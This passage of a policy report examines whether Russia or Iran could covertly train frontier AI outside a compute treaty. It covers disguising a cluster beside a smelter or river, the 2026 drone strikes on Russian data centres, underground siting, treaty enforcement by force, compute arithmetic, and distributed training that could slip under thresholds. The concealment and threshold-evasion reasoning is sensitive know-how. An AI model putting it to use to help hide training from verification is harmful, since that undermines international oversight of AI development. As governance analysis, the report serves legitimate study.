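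Inspectors could settle doubtful cases, but only with the host's consent. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites as a precedent the nuclear inspections that the United States and Russia carried out on each other, up to 18 a year. The treaty that provided for those inspections expired in February 2026, and a country outside an AI treaty would have no duty to admit inspectors.

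### Hiding beside a smelter or power station

A host that wanted to confuse foreign analysts would do best to put its training cluster next to a smelter, which draws an equally steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the size of a load cannot identify a site as an AI cluster. If Rusal closed half of its Krasnoyarsk smelter and a cluster used that electricity instead, an analyst with stolen grid data would see almost no change.

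Heat would be harder to interpret than at an isolated site. More than half of a smelter's electricity ends up as waste heat, so the Krasnoyarsk plant gives off about as much as a gigawatt cluster would. The American Landsat satellites record heat in squares about 100 metres across, which would blur the two together. The British company SatVu offers much sharper thermal images, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, day or night, according to DataCentreNews UK. Its picture of a large American bitcoin mine shows individual groups of chillers and transformers, and analysts can tell which are running, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*.

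The host could try to put the heat into the Yenisei. At Krasnoyarsk the river carries roughly 2,800 cubic metres of water a second, and the 714 MW from the computers would warm it by less than a tenth of a degree once it had mixed in:

714 MW ÷ (2,800 m³/s × 4.19 MJ per m³ per degree) = 0.06°C

Satellites might still detect a warmer streak near the outlet. Teague and colleagues note that satellites have tracked warm water from a 5,900 MW South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant releases about sixteen times as much heat as the cluster would. The Krasnoyarsk dam also keeps a long stretch of the river free of ice in winter, which would mask a small plume.

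A smelter could hide the cluster's electricity use and much of its heat, but not the accelerator purchases, and traders would notice the lost aluminium output within weeks. Without river cooling, the site would need around 350 outdoor cooling units of 2 MW each, which no smelter has.

### The strikes of October 2026

Russia started the exchange of attacks on data centres. A strike on 23 September cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, and Russian forces damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). By 8 October Meduza had counted eight companies with damaged or destroyed sites. The Russian Defence Ministry said the centres processed intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces.

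Ukraine began its response on the night of 7–8 October, when drones set fire to Yandex's data centre in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow. The data centre is on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies the arms industry, so outsiders could not tell at first which one Ukraine had meant to hit. Drones struck Yandex's site in Kaluga on 9 October and a third Yandex site, in Vladimir, two nights later.

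Ukrainian strikes completely shut down Yandex's data centres in Sasovo and Vladimir. In Kaluga, the strike knocked out several modules, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Yandex has six data centres in Russia, and the three that Ukraine hit have a combined capacity of about 115 MW. President Volodymyr Zelensky confirmed that Ukraine was retaliating. According to Benson's *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (2026), these were the first Ukrainian attacks aimed at data centres, although Ukraine had been bombing large Russian businesses' other infrastructure for months.

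The effects spread beyond Yandex, whose cloud service had about 64,000 customers, including retailers, internet providers and the Russian part of TikTok. Some people could not reach their money in Yandex Pay, and the company's taxi and food orders failed in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan. Yandex arranged for rival cloud companies to take over some customers and changed its terms of service so that it would not be liable for drone damage.

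On 14 October drones hit a data centre that Sberbank was building at Balakovo, on the Volga. The attack on the city killed one person and damaged several apartment buildings. The bank had planned to finish the site in early 2027 and install about 120,000 servers, which would have made it Sberbank's largest, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). *Ukraine Hits Russia’s $1 Billion Sberbank Mega Data Center*, from the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media, puts the cost at $1 billion. The drones also targeted energy sites next door, and satellites detected the fires, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones strike Sberbank mega data center in Saratov Oblast* (2026). Sberbank confirmed the attack and said its services were working normally, as expected, since the building was not yet in use.

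By 23 October drones had also hit a server site of VK's social network, VKontakte. That brought the total to five sites in five regions, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026).

*Russia Maps Out New Data Center Plans* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes a Moscow Times estimate that the sites hit in October held about 11% of Russia's data centre capacity. If that share covers only the three Yandex sites, it implies a national total of about 1,050 MW, but NF Group counts 1,800 MW. The estimate therefore either uses a narrower total or includes the VK and Sberbank sites.

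Yandex said on 10 November that it had restored access to about 97.16% and had permanently lost the other 2.84%. Those figures most likely refer to customers' data, much of which the company could copy from undamaged disks or other sites, so they don't measure how much of the equipment works. Experts cited by Euronews expected repairs to take months or even years.

### What happened to the supercomputers

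Yandex's three AI supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov in Sasovo and Galushkin in Vladimir, were all at sites that stopped completely. Yandex had not disclosed their condition when Antoniuk and Meduza reported on 12 October. They may have burned, been damaged by smoke or water, or only lost power.

Together they had about 3,800 A100s, equivalent in capacity to roughly 1,200 H100s. Replacing that capacity would take 150 servers and cost about $39 million at the price of the Indian servers. Yandex can easily afford this, but it would have difficulty finding the servers if imports have fallen as far as Russian sellers claim.

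A gigawatt site would be a much bigger target, but one raid would be unlikely to destroy it. Most long-range drones carry a few tens of kilograms of explosive, enough to wreck a hall or start a fire, and the site would have many halls. Its transformers and cooling units stand outdoors and are easier to disable, and a large transformer can take two years or more to replace. If the site's $34 billion cost is spread over five years, each day of standstill would waste about $19 million. But the host could surround a single site with air defences, which Russia cannot do for every data centre, refinery and power station.

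### How much safer Siberia is

Distance is the simplest protection from Ukrainian drones. The table gives approximate straight-line distances from Kharkiv, in north-eastern Ukraine.

| Place | Relevance | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Kaluga | Yandex site, hit | 500 km |
| Sasovo | Yandex site, hit | 620 km |
| Vladimir | Yandex site, hit | 740 km |
| Balakovo | Sberbank site, hit | 840 km |
| Leningrad nuclear plant | Possible power supply | 1,200 km |
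| Tyumen | Refinery hit in October 2025 | 2,100 km |
| Surgut | Largest gas power station | 2,600 km |
| Kemerovo | Capital of the Kuzbass | 3,300 km |
| Krasnoyarsk | Dam and smelter | 3,700 km |
| Bratsk | Dam and smelter | 4,300 km |
| Neryungri, Yakutia | Coal plant | 5,500 km |

The October targets were all well within the range that Ukrainian drones had shown a year earlier at Tyumen. The Ukrainian maker of the Flamingo cruise missile claims a range of 3,000 km, which would be enough to reach Surgut but not the Kuzbass or Krasnoyarsk. A longer flight gives Russian air defences more time to respond and leaves less weight for explosives.

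On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service overcame the distance by launching small drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases, including Belaya, which is within 100 km of Irkutsk. The drones destroyed or damaged a number of bombers. Such drones carry only a few kilograms of explosive, but a transformer is about as exposed as a parked bomber.

Moving the site to Siberia would therefore make regular bombardment by Ukraine unlikely, but sabotage would still be possible. It would not protect the site from the United States, whose bombers and submarines can reach any of these places. The war in Ukraine may be over by the time a gigawatt site could open, around 2030.

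### Building in mines

Underground data centres were proposed in October as a way to protect reserve sites, which hold backup copies. In November, Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said he would rather see data centres built underground than moved abroad. Kuzbass governor Ilya Seredyuk suggested lowering a building of 12 to 16 storeys into a worked-out coal pit and cooling it with water from underground rivers (Вести.ru). The state telecoms company Rostelecom has raised the idea of underground sites with the mining company Norilsk Nickel (Slashdot, *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Spur Hasty Russian Plans For Underground Data Centers*, 2026). Property expert Irina Komachenko prefers existing mines in the Urals and the Murmansk region, and points to former mines in Norway that already house servers (Вести.ru).

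An open pit gives much less protection than a deep mine. Its walls would stop a drone flying in low from the side, but a drone could still dive onto the roof of a building in the pit.

Officials and analysts disagree about the cost. The Energy Ministry expects construction and cooling to be cheaper in coal pits, according to RB.RU. Eldar Murtazin of Mobile Research Group told the Moscow Times that a data centre in a former mine could cost two to five times as much as one on the surface, because of expensive construction, groundwater and the difficulty of finding staff. He is a telecoms analyst, not a mining engineer, so his range is best treated as a rough estimate. The ministry may also have had open pits in mind, which have no rock overhead to support.

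The higher cost would apply to the building, not the chips. Bernstein puts everything except the computers at $12.7 billion, so Murtazin's range would add $13–51 billion. That would raise the cost of a site with smuggled H100s from $34 billion to $47–85 billion.

Cooling is the hardest technical problem. Even if the chillers stay on the surface, the operator has to bring 714 MW of heat out of the mine. Carrying it in air that warms by 15°C would take this much:

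714 MW ÷ (0.001 MJ per kg per degree × 15 degrees) = about 48,000 kg of air a second, or 40,000 m³

A large mine's fans move perhaps 1,000 cubic metres of air a second. Even with air moving at a brisk 10 metres a second, cooling the site would take 40 tunnels to carry hot air out and another 40 to bring fresh air in. Each tunnel would be 10 metres wide and 10 metres high, and no mine has ventilation on anything like that scale.

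Water carries far more heat. If it warms by 10°C, the flow is manageable:

714 MW ÷ (4.19 MJ per m³ per degree × 10 degrees) = 17 m³ a second

Eleven pipes one metre in diameter could carry that up, and eleven more could bring the cooled water back. Seredyuk's underground rivers would not be enough on their own. Pumping 1,000 cubic metres an hour out of a wet mine could remove about 12 MW, less than 2% of the heat. The rock could not absorb much either, because heat spreads through it only about ten metres a year.

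The Soviet Union solved a similar problem on a larger scale. Starting in the 1950s, it built three plutonium reactors inside a mountain at Zheleznogorsk, near Krasnoyarsk, and cooled them with water from the Yenisei. American analysts still identified the complex from satellite photographs in the 1960s.

A gigawatt cluster could work underground next to a large river, which would carry away its heat. Anywhere else, it would need cooling units on the surface, where satellites could detect them and drones could hit them. The power station would also be above ground unless the host used nuclear reactors. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts, so covert power for 100,000 H100s is conceivable. A gigawatt would take several such reactors.

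Building underground would still protect the accelerators. After a successful raid, the operator would have to replace pumps, coolers and transformers, which Russia can make or buy from China. Losing a hall of smuggled H100s could set the operator back years.

### Air attack on Iran and the Gulf

Iran has much less protection from air attack than Siberia. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, missile bases, air defences, and some fuel depots and gas facilities. American bombers joined on 22 June and dropped fourteen 13-tonne bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. Fordow lies under roughly 80 metres of rock, which is deep enough to protect it from any drone but did not keep it safe from the United States. Governments still disagree about how badly the bombs damaged its halls.

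Even civilian satellites picked up part of that operation. The Payne Institute's *Infrared Anomaly Near Fordow* describes a heat source near the plant that two satellites recorded 26 minutes apart, before the bombs fell. The institute thinks the heat probably came from an attack on the launch pads of Iranian air defence missiles.

Attacks in the 2026 war hit more of the civilian economy, including power stations, the gas plants at Asaluyeh and large steelworks. In March a strike in Tehran reportedly hit a data centre of Bank Sepah, a state bank that pays military salaries. On 1 March Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon advised its customers to move their work out of the region.

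A gigawatt site in Iran would be an obvious target while this war lasts, whatever it was training. Israel and the United States have already bombed industries with far less military value.

### Using force to uphold a treaty

Ukraine and Russia were already at war when Ukraine hit Yandex in response to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Each attack still had to comply with the laws of war, but neither country needed a new reason to use force. Bombing a training cluster to uphold an AI treaty would start an armed conflict, possibly with a country that had attacked no one.

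An attack on such a site would also be hard to justify in law. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so Russia or Iran would not breach it by hosting a cluster if they had not joined. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and Russia can veto any resolution. The treaty's members would therefore have to claim self-defence by arguing that training a model was an imminent armed attack, which few governments would accept today.

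*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to limit AI training, on the grounds that superintelligence built too early could cause human extinction. Supporters of force argue that, if that is right, a single outsider could defeat the agreement, and members would have little reason to keep their promises while it trained. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

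A cluster is also unusually well suited to a limited strike. Striking it would release no radiation, few people work inside, and a day's warning would let them leave. The owner could not easily replace the accelerators. Members might never have to strike, because the threat would make investors and suppliers hesitate to put $30 billion into such a site.

Past strikes on suspected weapons sites have had mixed results. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it. But after Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, and Iraq moved to a larger and more secret programme. A bombed AI programme could also become harder to find by splitting into smaller sites. Governments can also be wrong about a target. In 1998 the United States bombed a medicine factory in Sudan that it believed was making ingredients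 for chemical weapons, on evidence that most outside experts now consider weak.

Timing is another objection to a strike. An attack during construction would hit a site that has not yet trained a model and may never train one. After a training run, bombing the building would not destroy copies of the model kept elsewhere.

For Russia these arguments matter less than its roughly 4,300 nuclear warheads. Its doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens the country's sovereignty or territory. Ukraine has bombed refineries, bombers and data centres without provoking a nuclear response, which suggests that the threshold is high. But an American missile strike on Krasnoyarsk could be mistaken for an attack on Russia's nuclear forces. There are nuclear missile bases near Uzhur, in the same region, and near Irkutsk, and Russian commanders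 would have minutes to decide whether the incoming missiles were aimed at those. Russia knows that a government seeking a treaty to reduce the chance of extinction could hardly accept that risk.

Sabotage would be a more realistic threat to a Russian site. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other's most dangerous AI projects mainly through sabotage. States would start with espionage and cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if those failed. The computer worm Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without a declared attack. A buyer who relies on smugglers is especially exposed, since anyone along the route could tamper with the servers. Refusing to sell the chips would be safer still, and members could start years before the site was ready.

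Iran has no nuclear weapons, and its air defences have failed to stop repeated attacks, so a threat to bomb a cluster there would be believable. The threat might add very little, because Israel would probably bomb a large computing site it believed was serving the Revolutionary Guards without waiting for a treaty.

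## What a smaller or divided cluster could train

A host with fewer than 200 H100s, far fewer than a gigawatt cluster would hold, could break one of the strictest proposed treaties in six months. Matching the leading models of 2026 would take roughly 20,000 to 200,000 H100s and methods that the leading laboratories do not publish.

### The sum

Developers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, called its training compute:

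training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of that speed used × training time

Six months is 15.8 million seconds, so 10,000 H100s running at 35% of their peak of 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second would do:

10,000 × 990 trillion × 0.35 × 15.8 million = 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations

The table does the same sum for three clusters, allowing two kilowatts of power station output per chip.

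| H100-equivalents | Power | Operations in six months | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 MW | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 days | 11 months |
| 50,000 | 100 MW | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 16 hours | 67 days |
| 500,000 | 1,000 MW | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 hours | 1 week |

A host running a mix of smuggled chips might reach only 25% of their peak speed, which would cut the totals by a little under a third.

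### What published models needed

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in early December 2026 that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations each, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took more, about 5 × 10²⁶ by Epoch AI's estimate. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

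| Model | Operations | H100s needed for six months | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 730 | 1.5 MW |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 920 | 1.8 MW |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 18,300 | under 37 MW |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 92,000 | 180 MW |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10²⁷ | about 180,000 | about 370 MW |

The word "most" in Anthropic's statement may leave out the strongest Claude models. In a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that the statement is consistent with Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's largest models, having used more compute. He used a working guess of 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. He had suggested 1.3 × 10²⁷ for Mythos 5 in an earlier post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, so outside estimates can easily be off by several times.

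On these figures, 10,000 H100s could match the training compute of some of this year's Claude models in six months. Matching their quality is much harder, because the final run is a small part of the work. Anthropic probably had at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take less than 2% of what those chips can do in six months. Many of them serve customers, but others run the experiments that show how to make the final run efficient. Compute without good methods buys less. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

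### Which clusters would break a treaty

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any run above 10²². The ban would start at 10²³ for further training of an existing model. The draft would also require states to move any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a supervised site.

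The number of H100s that could reach the main limit in six months is tiny:

10²⁴ ÷ (990 trillion × 0.35 × 15.8 million) = about 183

They would fit into 23 servers, draw less than 400 kilowatts and cost about $6 million at the price of the Indian servers. The 10,000-chip cluster would exceed the limit in its first week. Faster 8-bit arithmetic would not help a developer stay under the limit, because every operation counts in full under the draft, whatever its precision.

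Sixteen H100s, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) prices at about $500,000, would need nearly six years to reach 10²⁴ operations but about seven months to reach the 10²³ limit on further training. So a developer who started from a downloaded model could break that limit with a cluster small enough to avoid supervision.

The limits are this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and better methods will produce more capable models with the same number of operations. The drawback is that the ban would cover new models the size of DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can already download.

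Other proposals are looser or work differently. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, suggested a cap of 10²⁷ operations in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Passing it in six months would take about 183,000 H100s and 370 MW. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposes banning AI systems above one threshold and regulating those above a lower one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would let developers pass the threshold if they met certain requirements.

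Under Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in July 2026, the United States and China would track 98.5% of AI chips and keep them in audited data centres (*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, 2026). The untracked 1.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 300,000, or about three-fifths of a gigawatt cluster.

Some developers now doubt that operations are the right thing to limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that this loss does not reflect anything a model learns later through reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's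 o3, for example, was more capable than GPT-4.5 despite a worse loss. Limiting operations still has a practical advantage when a host is uncooperative, because foreign analysts can estimate a cluster's maximum training compute from its chips and power supply but cannot measure the loss of a model they have never seen.

### What the present chips could fill

If the Russian government gathered every suitable accelerator in the country, it could build a cluster of 10,000 to 30,000 H100-equivalents, probably fewer than 20,000. The cluster would draw 20 to 60 MW. In six months it could do between 5.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to train at least ten models the size of DeepSeek-R1. The 8,888 accelerators from India would do nearly 5 × 10²⁵ operations on their own in the same time, if they are all in one place and working.

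Russia's stock of chips is probably still growing slowly. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. Morales's *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (2026) reports that most of the sellers exported only once. At $32,500 each, $108 million would buy about 3,300 H100s, but some of the chips went into drones and missiles.

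Iran could equip a cluster with a few hundred to perhaps 3,000 accelerators, which would draw at most about 6 MW. A cluster of 3,000 H100s could perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in six months, but one with 300 of the older A100s would need about a year to reach 10²⁴. If Amirkabir University's Simorgh computer matches about 41 A100s, it is equivalent to 13 H100s, just below the draft agreement's limit of 16.

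Both countries have enough power for clusters of this size. The 250 MW that Iran could plausibly protect would run about forty times as many H100s as the top of its range.

### Thirty megawatts here, two hundred there

The Energy Ministry's quickly connected 30 MW sites and the Stolypin Institute's network of 200 MW sites would both suit a host that cannot find a gigawatt in one place. According to ServerNews, the ministry has the Volga region and the Urals in mind for its sites, and the institute's would be in Eastern Siberia.

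A 30 MW site would hold about 15,000 H100s, so one or two such sites could hold all the accelerators Russia has now. A 200 MW site would hold 100,000 H100s and could match Grok 4's training compute in under six months. Five 200 MW sites could work as a one-gigawatt cluster if they could train one model together.

In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every batch, or step. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at two bytes each, a full exchange comes to 16,000 gigabits. With a step every ten seconds, a connection between two sites would have to carry 1,600 gigabits a second, which would need many dedicated fibre channels.

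A method called DiLoCo avoids most of this traffic. Each site has a complete copy of the model and trains it alone, on its own share of the data, for up to 500 steps. It then works out how far its parameters have moved from the shared starting point. A coordinator averages these changes across the *M* sites:

average change = (1/*M*) × sum over all sites of (starting parameters − new parameters)

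The coordinator updates the shared model with this average, adding some momentum from earlier updates, and sends the result back to every site. At 500 steps between exchanges, the trillion-parameter model would need only about 3.2 gigabits a second:

16,000 gigabits ÷ (500 × 10 seconds) = 3.2 gigabits a second

An ordinary leased line can carry that. The sites can be quite small. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so one copy of this model needs 16 terabytes, the combined memory of 200 H100s, plus working space.

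Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also keeps the slowest site from holding up the rest. The coordinator waits only for a minimum number of sites and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. If a site loses power, the others continue and it rejoins later. For a host that expects blackouts or drone attacks, this may matter more than the lower bandwidth requirement.

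### What the experiments lost

One of the largest experiments of 2025, DiLoCoX, partly trained a 107-billion-parameter model on 160 Nvidia A800 chips, with links between servers limited to one gigabit a second. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports a loss of 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary training (lower is better). The developers called the degradation negligible, which seems generous for a gap of that size. The slow links were simulated, so the test did not include the failures and delays of real distant sites.

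Google's test used a smaller model, with 12 billion parameters, but trained it across four regions of the United States on links of 2–5 gigabits a second. It matched the quality of training at a single site, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* is less optimistic. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, and 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one. Both figures fit a penalty equal to the number of sites raised to the power 0.195. The table applies this penalty to one gigawatt of compute, or 500,000 H100s.

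| Arrangement | Penalty | Useful operations in six months | Equivalent single site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site of 1,000 MW | none | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 1,000 MW |
| Five sites of 200 MW | 1.4 | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 730 MW |
| 33 sites of 30 MW | 2.0 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 500 MW |

Dividing a cluster can also keep one broken chip from interrupting the whole run, a benefit this rule leaves out. Google simulated 600,000 chips that each failed once a year and found that one undivided cluster used 69% of its capacity for useful work, while eight semi-independent groups used 94%. Real chips may fail less often. Meta's failure rate for Llama 3 works out to about one interruption per H100 every six years, and at that rate division would help much less. Google's actual training also used only about a thousand chips, so nobody has publicly shown that the method works near gigawatt scale.

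Distance is a smaller obstacle. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical American network with 4,800 km of fibre and 10 gigawatts of power, which could do 5 × 10²⁸ operations in about 100 days. Krasnoyarsk and Bratsk are only about 600 km apart. In Transformer's sceptical 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researcher Ege Erdil says that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible, but the article accepts that several small data centres might manage it. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, make the same distinction between a few linked clusters and a crowd of volunteers. They warn that developers could divide their computing to stay below legal thresholds. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by treating chips that work together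 over a network as one cluster. It also restricts research into distributed training.

Splitting a cluster would make it easier for Russia to find power, but 33 small sites would together need about twice as many accelerators as one large site to get the same result. Accelerators are much harder for Russia to obtain than electricity. Each 30 MW site would still be large enough to find by satellite.

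### Whether small clusters are gaining or losing importance

Better methods are making small clusters more useful. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks that, as AI speeds up research, a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any one run. A Russian cluster of 20,000 H100s could perform that many operations in under six months. Methods also spread through publications, leaks and people changing jobs. A host that obtained them would not have to repeat all the experiments behind them.

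Downloadable models help even more, because a host can skip most of the training. The best of them are only six to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. One of them, GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each in a test described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Running such a model takes only a few servers, which Iran almost certainly has. A treaty might stop new releases, but it could not remove the copies people already had.

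The counterargument is that the leading laboratories are growing much faster than any sanctioned host could. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expected roughly fourfold growth in 2026. A gigawatt of H100s would have equalled 29% of OpenAI's capacity then but would equal about 7% now, and 10,000 H100s would equal about 0.15% now. Anthropic's spending on compute is also growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Even China's large sites are well behind. The same page puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at about 78,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

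Which argument is stronger depends on whether a treaty exists. Without one, a Russian cluster of 20,000 H100s would fall further behind every year, and few people outside Russia would have reason to care what it trained. Under a treaty like the MIRI draft, members would stop training larger models while Russia, outside the treaty, continued. In six months, its 20,000 chips could do about 110 times the operations a member is allowed in one training run. Russia could also keep improving its methods for as long as the pause lasted.

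The forum user backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for treaties based on compute. Plan A, for example, relies on monitoring every cluster large enough to use new training methods, which becomes harder as the necessary size shrinks. Another participant concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He estimated that a model at the level of Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ operations even if new methods have made training three times as efficient. Russia's present chips could do this if the state gathered them in one place, but 3,000 H100s in Iran would need more than three years.
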